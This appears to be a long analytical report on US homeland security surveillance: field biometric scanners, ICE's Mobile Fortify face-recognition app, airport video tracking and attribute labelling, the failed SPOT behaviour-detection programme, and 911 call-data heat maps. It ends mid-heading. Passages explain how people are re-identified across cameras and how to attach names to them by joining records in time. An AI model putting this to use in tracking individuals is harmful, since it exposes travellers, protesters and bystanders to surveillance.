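An iris has a fine, random texture that differs even between identical twins and changes little over a lifetime. Iris matching can therefore be extremely accurate, but it needs a sharp close-up, usually taken in infrared light, of a person who keeps still. It also requires an earlier scan of that person's irises, and far fewer people have given an iris scan than a photograph.

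Faces are the easiest biometric to capture but the least dependable in the field. They change with age and resemble relatives' faces, and a beard or a turned head can hide part of them. A visa photograph is frontal and well lit, while a photograph taken by an agent may show a frightened person looking away at dusk. Tests that use portraits of cooperative subjects will therefore overstate how well the same software works on a sidewalk.

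Error rates can also vary by race. Gibbons-Shapiro (2026), in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, writes that Mobile Fortify is less accurate on darker skin. The concern is reasonable but hard to confirm for this app. In 2019 NIST found that many face recognition algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps, and in database searches NIST could not detect a gap for some of them. Mobile Fortify uses technology from NEC, a Japanese company that has long done well in NIST's tests, so the poor quality of street photographs may be a bigger problem than the algorithm.

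### The scanners ICE already has

In September 2025, without waiting for the adapter, ICE signed a contract worth about $4.6 million with BI2 Technologies, a Massachusetts company that sells a wireless handheld device for scanning irises, fingerprints and faces. The next contract was worth more than five times as much and was to start on June 1, 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE to spend $25M on iris recognition technology*.

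Project Salt Box's *ICE Awards $25 Million Iris-Scanning Contract to Bi2 Technologies* puts the number of devices at 1,570, up from 200 in the first contract. That is about $16,000 each, including access to the company's database of more than five million booking records. In a document summarized in Biometric Update's *ICE expands field biometric identification with $25M iris recognition contract*, ICE told the government's contracting office that no other vendor could combine the three scans with real-time access to such records, and that the devices help agents find people using false identities. Local police who do immigration work for ICE can also use the devices.

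This purchase cost more than 140 times the maximum for a DHS251-005 feasibility study. It also seems inconsistent with the reasoning behind the topic. Some DHS agencies don't let their staff use a Bluetooth fingerprint reader on security grounds, yet ICE bought wireless scanners without requiring the system to pass FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services.

Demand for iPhone scanners outlasted the feasibility studies, though. In May 2026 the Coast Guard was still asking companies what iOS-compatible devices they could offer. Biometric Update's *US Coast Guard seeks iOS-compatible biometric devices for at-sea identity checks* reports that its crews collect biometrics at sea with the Javelin XL, a rugged Android handheld with a four-finger sensor and a dual iris camera. If an adapter from the 2025 round had been ready for use, the Coast Guard would have been an obvious customer.

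### Mobile Fortify

The most widely used scanner, Mobile Fortify, needs no accessory. An ICE or CBP agent points a phone's camera at someone's face and gets back a name and biographical details. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in the summer of 2025. SAN's *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* recounts that, according to user manuals 404 Media obtained, the app searches 200 million images and can also read fingerprints through the camera.

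The app's image sources include CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which matches the faces of international passengers, along with Border Patrol systems and IDENT, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, adds that the app apparently searches photos from CBP's trusted traveler program. Hubbard (2026), in *Mission Creep*, also lists the FBI and the State Department as sources. People gave the government many of these photographs to be able to travel.

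Contactless fingerprints were inadequate for OBIM's services in late 2024. By mid-2025, agents were apparently using them to search IDENT. Either OBIM had changed its rule or DHS had decided to accept less reliable prints. Either way, the case for a special cable weakened, at least for ICE.

Illinois and Chicago allege that DHS launched the app around June 2025 and had used it more than 100,000 times by the time they sued in January 2026. That would average 400 to 500 scans a day. The total is a count of uses, not people, and an agent may scan the same face twice.

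Before this, ICE had largely limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. Now agents use it on people they meet in the street. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of Border Patrol agents using it on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois. Agents have also scanned protesters, people observing immigration operations and people who turned out to be US citizens, according to The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability*.

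The best-documented error comes from an agent's testimony. The app had produced more than one answer for a woman, so at least one was wrong, and the agent said he "didn't know" which was correct. Agents detained her anyway. The Biggish reports that they did so because she spoke Spanish, she was with people they suspected of being noncitizens, and the app had returned a "possible match".

The case shows how a weak match can do harm. The agent treated an uncertain answer as one more reason for suspicion, when it was barely evidence of anything. A single case can't establish how often the app is wrong. To estimate that, DHS would have to compare the app's answers with identities it later confirmed by other means, and publish the result.

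DHS launched the app to "determine or verify" people's identities. WIRED reviewed internal records and reported that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street, according to an extract in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*. "Verify" is misleading because an agent who doesn't know who someone is has no claimed identity to check, so the app has to search the whole database and return the best candidates.

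Smart glasses could make this kind of scanning even less noticeable. In March 2026 the Independent reported that immigration agents in six states had worn their own Meta glasses, which can take photos, record video and answer questions about what the wearer sees. In Illinois, California and North Carolina, agents appeared to be recording or photographing members of the public. DHS said that it has no contract with Meta for the glasses and that agents are not authorized to record with personal devices. Gibbons-Shapiro thinks agents were probably using the glasses to identify faces in real time, but the reported incidents show only that agents may have recorded people, and any link to Mobile Fortify is speculation so far.

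### For and against scanning people in the street

The practical case for field scanning is strongest in the situation DHS described in its topic, where an officer far from the nearest office has stopped someone without papers. A one-minute scan could save both of them a long drive and spare the person hours in custody if they would have been released anyway. Names are also poor identifiers, since people share them, misspell them and lie about them. A fingerprint can distinguish an innocent driver from a wanted man with the same name.

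It is less clear whether face scanning speeds the release of citizens. A scan can clear someone only if it finds that person's record. For a citizen who isn't in the database, "no match" proves nothing, and a suspicious agent may read it as a sign of illegal entry. Enrolling more citizens would make the app better at clearing them, but enrollment is what many of its opponents least want. Some agents have also relied on the app over documents such as a birth certificate, according to Gibbons-Shapiro. If an agent does so after a false match, the app will prolong a wrongful stop.

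Consent is the other main point of dispute. Nobody can refuse a Mobile Fortify scan, according to an internal DHS privacy document that 404 Media obtained. At airports, by contrast, US citizens can decline CBP's face scan and show a passport. The DHS document sets a 15-year retention period, regardless of citizenship. DHS keeps the photo and location even if the app finds no match, according to the legal-aid site LawHelpNY.

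DHS told the Washington Post that the app is subject to "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on the access, use and retention of data. The limits on access may well be strict, but outsiders can't check them. The claim about retention is hard to accept, because the same 15-year limit applies to a person under a deportation order and a passer-by whom the app failed to recognize.

How long records are kept matters because they can move between agencies. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses court records from Maine to trace how ICE's information on a person can reach CBP's border screening systems. These are case records, not necessarily face scans, but they make it more plausible that a street encounter could affect how someone is screened at the airport. LawHelpNY mentions reports of people losing TSA PreCheck,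 the faster security lane, after agents scanned them, though the timing alone can't establish that the scan was the cause.

For protesters and observers, a perfectly accurate system would be worse than a flawed one, because it would give the government a reliable list of who was there. This seems to be the strongest argument against unrestricted use. Better cameras and algorithms can reduce false matches, but only a rule about whom agents may scan would protect people who have done nothing to justify a search.

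### Lawsuits, bills and a wider rollout

In November 2025, a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote to the DHS chief privacy officer. The coalition called the use of the app reckless and asked ICE to stop using it immediately (EPIC, 2025).

Illinois and Chicago sued two months later. They argue that federal law restricts when officers may collect biometrics inside the country, and that DHS ignores those limits by scanning people without individual suspicion, before it knows whether they are citizens. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes the complaint. The complaint's figures and descriptions are allegations, although its points about refusal and retention agree with the department's privacy document. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether the app is legal.

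Separately, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is suing for records about how ICE uses Mobile Fortify. The group's page, *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*, relies partly on what "reports indicate" to describe the app's functions, a sign of how little DHS has published.

In January 2026 Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, introduced H.R. 7124 to limit the use of Mobile Fortify. Senator Ed Markey followed in February with a bill to ban DHS from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance inside the country. Republicans control the House, and Thompson's bill had not advanced by June.

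ICE was also planning to give face recognition to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). DHS had already released a simpler app for local officers who enforce immigration law under 287(g) agreements. After a scan, it displays an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let the person go, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* describes. An officer who sees only that instruction is even less likely to spot a bad match than the agent who had to choose between two answers.

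## AI analysis of airport camera footage

The airport camera projects in the leak probably came at least partly from another topic in the 2025 round, DHS251-003, "On-Person Screening Stream of Commerce Analysis Tool". On-person screening is TSA's term for checks on passengers' bodies and clothes rather than their bags, such as body scanners, metal detectors and pat-downs. Taken literally, the title describes a tool for recording what passengers normally look like, wear and carry when they reach a checkpoint. This is much more mundane than the surveillance system described in news coverage, but the two need much the same software.

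### What DHS wanted to measure

The leaked records include an abstract from Toyon Research Corporation, a California engineering company. According to Toyon, DHS wants a video tool that can, in real time, "automatically identify and catalog anthropometric characteristics" relevant to on-person screening. Anthropometric characteristics are bodily measurements such as height and build. This wording is probably close to the department's own, because companies often begin an abstract by restating the agency's requirement. Toyon's software would first find each airline passenger in the picture and describe the person's characteristics, then track that person through the video.

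If DHS followed its habit of funding two or three companies per topic, the feasibility studies cost no more than about $525,000 in total.

Developers could use such a catalog to train body scanner software, which needs realistic examples to learn to distinguish a weapon from a thick seam, a hair bun or a knee brace. According to the wiki page *Screening; Passenger, Luggage, & Cargo*, developers make and scan many test objects by hand, which takes a lot of labor, but newer tools can instead simulate travelers complete with clothing, shoes and hair. These simulations are only useful if they resemble real travelers. In 2020 DHS put $1 million into machine learning for explosives detection equipment, according to Security Magazine's *DHS awards $1 million to support machine learning development for airport security* (2020).

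DHS has used "stream of commerce" in this sense before. Defense Daily's *DHS S&T Silicon Valley Program Issues Call for Object Recognition Algorithms* describes an earlier request for software to classify the contents of "passenger stream-of-commerce images", so that developers could later build better detectors for explosives and prohibited items. HSToday's *DHS S&T Awards $199K to Birmingham Start-Up for Passenger Property Screening* reports that Analytical AI, a startup in Birmingham, Alabama, won $199,536 under that request to recognize common items in passengers' bags. DHS251-003 appears to apply the same idea to people.

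As scanners change to let passengers keep more clothing on, scanner designers need to know more about what people wear. In 2021, SAM Daily carried a TSA call for on-person screening ideas that came with a "Shoe Study Reference Brief", so the agency was already researching footwear. Biometric Update reported that by January 2025, DHS was developing body scanners that could let passengers keep on light jackets, sweaters and shoes, along with panels that would scan people as they walked past. TSA stopped making most passengers take off their shoes in July 2025.

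The department's news release of January 6, 2025, reproduced in Granted AI's *DHS Opens Solicitation for Small Businesses to Apply for Funding*, also fits this reading. It summarizes the round's topics in four phrases, of which only "data analysis tools" could cover the passenger tool. Public Spend Forum instead describes the tool as "real-time analysis of individuals and goods in transit", but it seems to have misread "stream of commerce" as freight.

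The main difficulty for the scanner-design reading is that the leaked projects, as Biometric Update described them, would also track people and raise alerts.

Tracking software recognizes the same person from one video frame to the next. A passenger who spends 20 seconds in view of a camera recording 30 frames a second appears in 600 frames, and without tracking, the software would count 600 passengers. Toyon wrote of tracking people across "a video stream", in the singular, which suggests tracking within one camera's view rather than across a whole airport.

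The real-time requirement is harder to explain, since a statistician could process the footage overnight. Real-time processing might allow the system to discard video as soon as it has counted the people in it, or allow a scanner to adjust to the next passenger.

Alerts fit least well. They could be harmless. DHS has wanted for years to let passengers screen themselves, and Defense Daily quotes a notice asking for technology that would tell people about an alarm while they are still taking things off, so that fewer of them need a pat-down. An alert of that kind means "you forgot your belt". But an alert could also go to a security officer and concern a person's behavior, and the published descriptions don't settle which kind the companies had in mind. (A company might also have added alerts to make its product easier to sell.)

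DHS251-003 is therefore most likely meant to gather data for designing and testing scanners. But such a tool could also fit into a larger system that DHS is planning. Its Screening at Speed program, which develops faster checkpoints, plans to combine new scanners with "wide-area surveillance" and risk-based screening, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

A catalog of passengers could make screening fairer. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that TSA lacked the data to tell whether its methods sent some groups of passengers for extra screening more often than others. To find out, TSA would need to know how many people with turbans, braids or prosthetic limbs pass through without an alarm. These labels are sensitive, though, because headwear can reveal a person's religion. The system would become surveillance if it stored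 a record that a particular man in a turban passed camera 12 at 9:14, rather than only a statistic such as the number of turbans per thousand passengers.

### From a camera image to a searchable record

Video analytics software first uses a neural network to draw a box around everything it classifies as a person in a frame, with a confidence score for each box. The operator sets a minimum score. A low minimum includes people who are half hidden but also produces boxes around coats and cardboard cutouts.

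The software then connects the boxes from one frame to the next. It predicts where each person will be a fraction of a second later, compares the prediction with the new boxes, and gives the best match that person's temporary number. If two people cross paths, it can swap their numbers and attribute each person's later movements to the other.

Following someone to another camera is harder, because several minutes may pass before the person reappears and the second camera may show them from behind. The usual method, re-identification, uses a neural network to turn each image of a person into a list of numbers, as with a face template. The network is trained to produce similar lists for images of the same person. The system compares the lists from both cameras and can rule out matches that would require someone to walk impossibly fast.

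Another network labels what appears in the footage, for example "backpack, 93 percent" or "red jacket, 88 percent". Researchers were working on this for homeland security uses long before the current AI boom. *Person Attribute Search For Large-Area Video Surveillance*, which won a best paper award at a homeland security technology conference in 2011, presents a tool for finding someone from a witness's description, using features visible at a distance, such as clothing and hair color.

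*Assisted video surveillance of persons-of-interest* (USPTO.report), a patent filing from the same period, describes how such a search works. The system cuts each moving person out of the frame and saves the image in a record, then compares the records with information about the person it is looking for and returns candidate matches. The government has certain rights in the invention, which usually means it paid for some of the research.

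These records take up little space. If each passenger's labels, times and camera numbers came to one kilobyte, a day's records for 3 million people would fit in three gigabytes, less than many phones use for photos. An airport that deletes its footage after a month could keep the records for decades. An alert is a saved search that runs on every new record and notifies someone when it finds a match.

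A clothing description works without a face or a name, so it can be used on anyone, including people seen from behind, until they change clothes. Face recognition works only on people who are already in a database.

Within one airport visit, that may be long enough. Suppose that 3 percent of the people in a terminal have a green jacket, 10 percent a gray backpack, 20 percent white sneakers and 25 percent glasses. If these features are independent, the share of people with all four is:

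0.03 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.00015

Labels such as "gray backpack" that identify nobody on their own can pick out a single traveler when combined. In a terminal of 5,000 people, fewer than one person on average would fit the combined description by chance.

The footage can also be used to identify passengers by name. Every passenger stops at a podium where TSA checks identity documents. If a camera covers the podium, the time of the check connects a passenger in a green jacket to a document, and the system can then attach a name to everything that passenger did before and after. Toyon does not mention such a link in its proposal, and a tool for scanner statistics does not need one. Adding it would mean joining two sets of records by time.

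### How accurate the software is

Detection is the most reliable part of the analysis. Tracking works well in easy conditions but can deteriorate quickly in hard ones. ByteTrack, a widely used tracking method from 2021, scored 77 out of 100 for keeping the right identity attached to each person in MOT17, a standard set of street and shopping mall videos. Its score fell to about 53 on videos of dance groups, who dress alike and keep crossing in front of one another. It detected the dancers well enough but confused them with one another. Newer trackers do better on both tests, but a sports team or school group in matching shirts would still be hard to track at an airport.

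Re-identification results vary even more. On MSMT17, a set of images of about 4,100 people from 15 cameras on a university campus, the 2022 system CLIP-ReID ranked the right person first about 89 percent of the time after training on images from the same cameras. In other research from the early 2020s, systems trained on images from elsewhere often did so less than half the time on the same set. The lower figure is more relevant to TSA, which would want to install one product at hundreds of airports without retraining it for each.

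Some tests of software that labels people's clothing have overstated its accuracy. In 2021, Jia and colleagues pointed out that many of the same people appeared in both the training and test sets of PETA, a popular collection of pedestrian images. When they tested only on people who were not in the training set, average accuracy fell from the mid-80s to the low 70s, on a scale where guessing scores 50. General-purpose AI models have since become much better at describing people in images, so these figures probably understate what a company could do in 2026.

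Small errors add up when a search needs several labels. If each label is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five labels in a description will be right 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A search that requires all five to match would miss about two in five of the people it should find. Accepting four matches would find more of them but also return more of the wrong people.

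Crowds are the most obvious source of error, since people in a line hide one another from the camera. Lighting is another, because a navy coat can look black under one lamp and blue under the next. Software trained on passengers in Phoenix in July may also do badly in Minneapolis in January. CINA (2020), a DHS-backed research center at George Mason University, warned that older or poorly adjusted cameras may record video too poor for identifying people. At checkpoints, passengers take off their jackets and put down their bags, which changes their descriptions while the system is trying to follow them.

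In 2020, CINA was backing work at Purdue and Notre Dame on a tool that analyzes whole bodies as well as faces to compensate for poor footage, and said that it was "producing reliable results". George Mason University's *Joint Exploitation of Personal and Premises Surveillance Video* (2025) announced software that lets DHS identify suspects by face and body even in low-quality video. Both descriptions come from the institution promoting the work, and neither gives an error rate. They do show that DHS wanted to recognize people by their bodies for criminal investigations, separately from any interest in scanner design.

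### Three million passengers a day

Even very accurate software gives mostly false alerts if it looks for something rare enough. A DHS notice on FedOps says TSA screens 3 million passengers a day, which is about right for a busy day, and projects 10 million within a decade, which seems high.

Suppose that ten passengers a year are planning an attack, almost certainly an overestimate, and that the software flags nine of them. The share of alerts that are correct is:

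correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + innocent passengers × false alert rate)

At 3 million passengers a day, or about 1.1 billion a year, the results for three assumed false alert rates are:

| False alert rate | False alerts a day | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 11 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.1 million | 1 in 122,000 |
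| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 11,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

TSA screens passengers at more than 400 airports, so 3,000 false alerts a day would be about seven per airport, which may be manageable. The bigger problem is that officers who rarely or never see a correct alert learn to wave people through, so the software adds little security even when it is right. An officer who handles seven alerts a day would see about 2,500 a year, and could work an entire career without seeing a correct one.

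The result is very different if the software looks for something common. If one passenger in 20 walks toward the scanner with a phone or belt still on, and the software catches 90 percent of them with the same false alert rate of 1 in 1,000, it would give 135,000 correct alerts a day and fewer than 3,000 false ones. About 98 percent of its alerts would be right. A false alert would also delay the passenger only for the moment it takes to check a pocket. Whether the alerts in the leaked projects are a good idea therefore depends much more on what they are for than on how good the software is.

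### The failure of behavior detection

TSA has already tried to pick out dangerous passengers by watching them. Under a program called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which it rolled out widely in 2007, trained officers looked for signs of stress, fear or deception. They gave points for each sign and sent passengers with high scores for extra screening or to the police. A SPOT checklist that the Intercept published in 2015 included exaggerated yawning and excessive throat clearing.

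By November 2013 TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT, according to GAO. The auditors looked at reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people are no better than chance, or only slightly better, at spotting deception from behavior. A DHS study had found that SPOT worked better than random selection, but GAO judged the study's methods too weak to support that finding. GAO also found that police arrested 365, or 0.6 percent, of the roughly 61,000 passengers whom officers had picked out at 49 airports over two years. It recommended that TSA limit future funding for the program until it had evidence that the method worked.

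TSA cut its list of signs to 36 and gathered sources to support them. In July 2017, GAO reported that 175 of the 178 sources contained no valid evidence, and many were news or opinion pieces. TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs. By then TSA was eliminating the separate job of behavior detection officer and moving those officers into ordinary screening, although some screeners kept using the technique.

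DHS had meanwhile tried to automate the task. Its Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) project used sensors to look for physical signs of hostile intent. Defense Daily reported plans to add a camera that would read fleeting facial expressions. Paul Ekman, the psychologist best known for studying such expressions, advised the project. He thought computers could read them, but that nobody had yet funded the necessary research.

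SPOT is a poor comparison for a tool that labels shoes. A person can check a label such as "boots" by looking at the picture, but nobody can check "hostile intent" that way. Real attackers are also so rare that there are almost no examples to train the software on. Better cameras would have done little for SPOT, because there was no good evidence for its basic assumption about behavior.

The comparison is much stronger for software that flags "abnormal" behavior, as some of TSA's earlier video projects were meant to do. Such software can learn what most passengers do and flag anything different. But most unusual behavior at an airport comes from people who are lost, late, disabled, afraid of flying or traveling with a toddler, and an attacker who has rehearsed may look more normal than any of them.

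### What TSA's cameras already do

TSA was paying for checkpoint video analytics at least four years before the 2025 round. In February 2021, DHS gave $199,950 to Lauretta AI, a Massachusetts startup, to adapt its software for airport self-screening, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS awards COVID-19 response funds for airport self-screening technology* (2021). The software was meant to confirm that passengers followed the screening steps correctly and to detect abnormal behavior. DHS funded the work under a COVID-19 program, but the effort had begun before the pandemic, according to CBRNE Central.

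Deep North, another startup, received a similar sum at about the same time, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Small Video Analytics Contract To Help With Checkpoint Self-Screening*. Route Fifty's *TSA explores video analytics for better security screening* (2021) described how its system would check social distancing, measure how long passengers spent in contact with officers and flag anomalous behavior. Most of these functions concern health and efficiency, with the flagging of anomalous behavior added for security.

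CBP had a similar project for its airport lines. The company KickView won an award to count the people in them and measure how fast they moved, so that managers could prevent bottlenecks. HSToday reported that its product also gives "detailed event and threat alerts". An agency that buys such a product to count people may therefore also get threat detection, which it could turn on later without a new purchase.

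These were small early awards, and they don't show that TSA put the software into daily use. TSA's entries in the public AI inventory include Automated Field Data Collection, a name that suggests measurement more than searching for suspects.

Face recognition at checkpoints is a separate system and is much further along. At many podiums, a camera compares the passenger's face with the photo on the identity document. According to ExecutiveGov, TSA instead uses CBP's Traveler Verification Service for some PreCheck members, comparing the live face with photos the passenger has already given the government. Both methods check a passenger's identity at one moment, in good light, while the passenger stands still.

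Face recognition and video tracking were meant to work together. When TSA began a round of face recognition tests in Detroit in 2021, Biometric Update described the Lauretta and Deep North projects as "non-biometric passenger monitoring" to support self-service biometric screening. Video tracking is one way to catch someone who shows their face at the entrance to an unstaffed lane and then swaps places with another person partway through.

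Travelers have less control over video analysis than over face photos. A passenger can decline the photo and ask an officer to check the document by eye, but can't opt out of a ceiling camera or know whether it only records or also generates descriptions. "Non-biometric" is technically a fair label for clothing analysis, but it can make the tracking sound more anonymous than it is. Body measurements such as height or build are closer to biometric data, and DHS apparently requested them in DHS251-003.

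### Cameras in other public places

DHS has also sought AI to watch cameras at "soft targets", places such as train stations and stadiums that are open to crowds and have little security. In June 2023 it gave $199,500 to Analytical AI, which had also worked on passengers' bags, for software that links objects such as unattended luggage to people and follows those people from when they enter an area until they leave. Baker (2023) described the award in *US Homeland Security invests in object detection and tracking algorithms*.

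The practical case for AI analysis is that nobody is watching most surveillance cameras. When a guard does notice an abandoned suitcase, finding out who left it usually means searching hours of footage. Identifying the owner quickly can distinguish a forgetful commuter from a bomber and avoid a station evacuation. DHS already had tools to speed up such searches. According to American Security Today, one program in its FOVEA suite condenses all the movement in a recording into a very short summary, which an investigator can click to reach the original footage.

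According to FedScoop, an expert at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned that the breadth of the department's request risked blanket surveillance, with AI monitoring every camera feed that had previously gone unwatched. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), by Jay Stanley of the ACLU, makes the general argument that people tolerate cameras partly because they know that hardly anyone watches the footage. Guards' attention is limited, so they save it for places and people they have some reason to watch, but software removes that limit.

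Detecting abandoned luggage is among the most sympathetic uses of this software, and the alert concerns a bag, not a person. But the software can't predict who will leave a bag behind, so a system that follows owners from entry to exit has to follow everyone. FOVEA-style searching is less intrusive because investigators review footage only after something has happened. It is also slower, which matters if the bag contains a bomb. A reasonable compromise would be to track everyone but delete the tracks within an hour or so unless someone reports an incident. That would preserve most of the security benefit and prevent the system from becoming a long-term record of who goes where.

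DHS was interested in tracking people without their cooperation long before it could do so well. In 2012 it paid Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, $99,973.78 for a feasibility study titled *Remote Identification and Tracking of Non-Cooperative Subjects (REMIT-NCS)*. "Non-cooperative" here means anyone who isn't posing for the camera, which includes nearly everyone in a train station. Unlike airline passengers, commuters haven't agreed to go through a security check.

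## Predicting incidents from 911 calls

The 911 project would use records of people's calls for help. According to press summaries of the leak, Cassius LLC proposed the project. Biometric Update says its predictions may be the most politically sensitive part of the leaked material. Mapping or predicting incidents nationwide would first require combining records from thousands of local centers, and those records were not designed to be combined.

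### From a phone call to a record

When someone dials 911, the phone network uses the caller's approximate location to route the call to a center, and sends the center the phone number and the best location available. For a landline, this is the address on file. A cell phone estimates its own position, and the estimate may be off by a few meters or put the caller in the building next door. Internet phones are harder to locate because their owners can plug them in anywhere. HigherGov's *911 Voice-over-IP Telephone Dispatchable Location System* (2023) describes an earlier DHS research topic on this problem, which sought software that would detect when such a phone connected from a new place and give the center a "dispatchable location", one precise enough to send an ambulance to.

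The call-taker asks what is happening and types the answers into a computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, which opens an incident record. The record usually contains the location, a type code such as "burglary" or "chest pain", a priority, free-text notes, and the times when the call came in and responders set off, arrived and finished. Afterwards the responders often add a code for the outcome.

The type code reflects what the caller reported, which may not be what happened. Someone who hears fireworks may report "shots fired", and five witnesses to one car crash can make five calls. Some calls are accidental. In the winter of 2022–23, dispatchers in Colorado ski areas received many automatic crash alerts from iPhones whose owners were skiing. Software trained on the raw calls would have treated these false alerts as real car crashes.

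Computer-aided dispatch (CAD) systems also store work that police officers start themselves, such as traffic stops, often in the same table as the 911 calls. The "calls for service" data that an analyst downloads from a city may therefore include both.

### Thousands of centers

The United States has roughly 6,000 centers that answer 911 calls, mostly run by counties and cities. They buy their software from different vendors and choose their own codes for types of incidents. A center in California might log a burglary as 459, its section number in the state penal code, while one in another state uses an abbreviation. Anyone merging the records needs a translation table for each center and has to update it whenever that center changes its codes.

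In StateScoop's *NHTSA selects vendor to test new 911 data-exchange model*, Laurie Flaherty, coordinator of the federal National 911 Program, said a common data standard hadn't been important in past decades, when the systems couldn't communicate anyway. Her program had just hired a consulting firm, Mission Critical Partners, to test a standard called DataPath. The pilot began with the easier part of the data, the administrative records managers use for decisions, and left the calls themselves for later. The program's *911 DataPath Evaluation Report* (2023) assessed the pilot against goals including uniform data, automated handling and role-based sharing, in which people see only the information their job requires.

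Dispatch systems have the same problem during emergencies. ExecutiveGov reported that DHS was paying the IJIS Institute, a nonprofit, up to $731,000 to develop standards for passing information between CAD systems. Some places have trouble combining even their own records. Security Magazine's *Emergency communications center identifies trends in 911 call data* (2022) reported that Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, was buying software to bring 911 data from several systems into one place.

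Next Generation 911 (NG911) replaces the old telephone equipment with internet-based networks. *Transition to Next Generation 911 (NG911)*, from DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that 911 centers will be able to receive text, images and video as well as voice calls. A center can also pass a call and its data to another center more easily. But NG911 doesn't give centers a shared set of incident codes, so a burglary can still be coded differently in neighboring counties. Products from different vendors also may not work together. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Launches Lab to Test Next-Gen 911 System Compatibility* describes a laboratory that DHS opened in 2025, where vendors can test compatibility remotely before installing anything.

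Some 911 call centers already use AI to sort incoming calls by urgency, translate and transcribe them, and pick out background noises that a person can't hear, according to a 2025 CISA summary. Transcription would matter most to a national platform because it makes everything the caller said searchable, while an ordinary CAD record holds a code and a few typed notes.

### What DHS asked for

The title of topic DHS251-002 lists data analysis, situational awareness and cybersecurity as aims for NG911 centers. Emergency managers use "situational awareness" to mean knowing what is happening as it happens. Public Spend Forum summarizes the topic as improving data handling and cybersecurity for emergency response systems. Neither the title nor the summary mentions crime, police or prediction.

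Data analysis can help 911 centers detect cyberattacks, which often look like emergencies. In a telephony denial-of-service attack, someone floods a center with fake calls so that real callers can't get through. CISA publishes case studies of one center that suffered such attacks over several years and of another where malware hit the dispatch system. To notice an attack early, a center has to know how many calls to expect. If it averages 100 calls in a given hour, the number will usually vary by chance between about 80 and 120, so 160 calls would be a warning of either a disaster or an attack. A map of the calls could help distinguish the two, because calls about a tornado come from along its path. A platform with heat maps and forecasts would therefore be a reasonable response to the topic even if DHS had no interest in policing.

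If Cassius won its award under this topic, it received at most about $175,000 for a five-month feasibility study. That is about $29 for each 911 center in the country, too little to build a working national system. It might have paid for a demonstration using records from a few centers.

DHS had paid for related work before, giving two feasibility contracts to ElanTech, a small company in Columbia, Maryland, in its 2016 SBIR round. One, for $99,998, was to monitor and analyze ambulance services in real time, according to Inknowvation's *EMS Data Analytics in Real-time (EMS DART)*. The other, for $99,860, seems more like the leaked project. Inknowvation's *Social Media and CAD Correlation (SMaCC)* says it would have combined social media posts with dispatch records to support decisions and "pre-emptive response".

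DHS had been paying to protect NG911 centers for years before it published DHS251-002. SecureLogix, a company in San Antonio, announced a Phase II award of $997,526.67 to protect the centers from denial-of-service attacks, ransomware and other threats. In September 2024 it won another contract, worth up to $248,901, for software to analyze the multimedia content the centers receive, according to HigherGov's *70RSAT24C00000037*.

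### How a heat map works

The closest parallel to the leaked platform is a project described by NIST. Fire departments provide their dispatch records for analysis, and the data is then stored without identifying details in a shared cloud database called the Fire Data Lab. The database holds records of millions of calls from across the western United States. Authorized users can compare departments, look for regional trends and forecast incidents by time and location.

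A national 911 platform would need the same steps. It would collect records from each center, convert their codes to a common list and merge duplicate calls. It would then delete names and phone numbers, including names that call-takers type into the notes, and put the result in one database. DHS doesn't run the local centers, so the platform would also depend on thousands of data-sharing agreements.

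Drawing every call as a dot produces a map that is hard to read where there are many calls. A heat map instead spreads each call over the area around it and adds up the overlaps. The usual method is kernel density estimation. The density at a point x is:

f(x) = (1 / (n h²)) × Σ K(dᵢ / h), where K(u) = (1 / 2π) × e^(−u² / 2)

Here n is the number of calls, dᵢ is the distance from x to call i, and Σ means the sum over all the calls. K is the bell curve that determines how a call's influence fades with distance, and h, the bandwidth, sets how far that influence reaches. Multiplying f(x) by n gives the density in calls per unit of area.

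Suppose four calls came from a straight street, at 0, 100, 200 and 600 meters from one end. The table gives the density, in calls per square kilometer, at five places on the street for two bandwidths.

| Place on the street | Calls from there | Density, h = 200 m | Density, h = 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 9.9 | 72 |
| 100 m | 1 | 11.2 | 81 |
| 200 m | 1 | 10.4 | 72 |
| 400 m | 0 | 6.7 | 0.04 |
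| 600 m | 1 | 4.7 | 64 |

With the wider bandwidth, the spot at 400 meters, where nobody called, looks hotter than the spot at 600 meters, where somebody did. The 400-meter spot almost vanishes from the map when the bandwidth is narrower. An analyst can therefore create or remove a hot spot by changing the bandwidth, without changing any data, and neither map is wrong. A police chief or reporter who sees only the colored map can't tell which bandwidth the analyst chose.

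Heat maps of raw calls also mostly show where people are. A downtown full of office workers will be red on a weekday, even if each worker is safe. Dividing by population helps, but the census counts people where they live, and many people who call from downtown live elsewhere.

### From the map to a forecast

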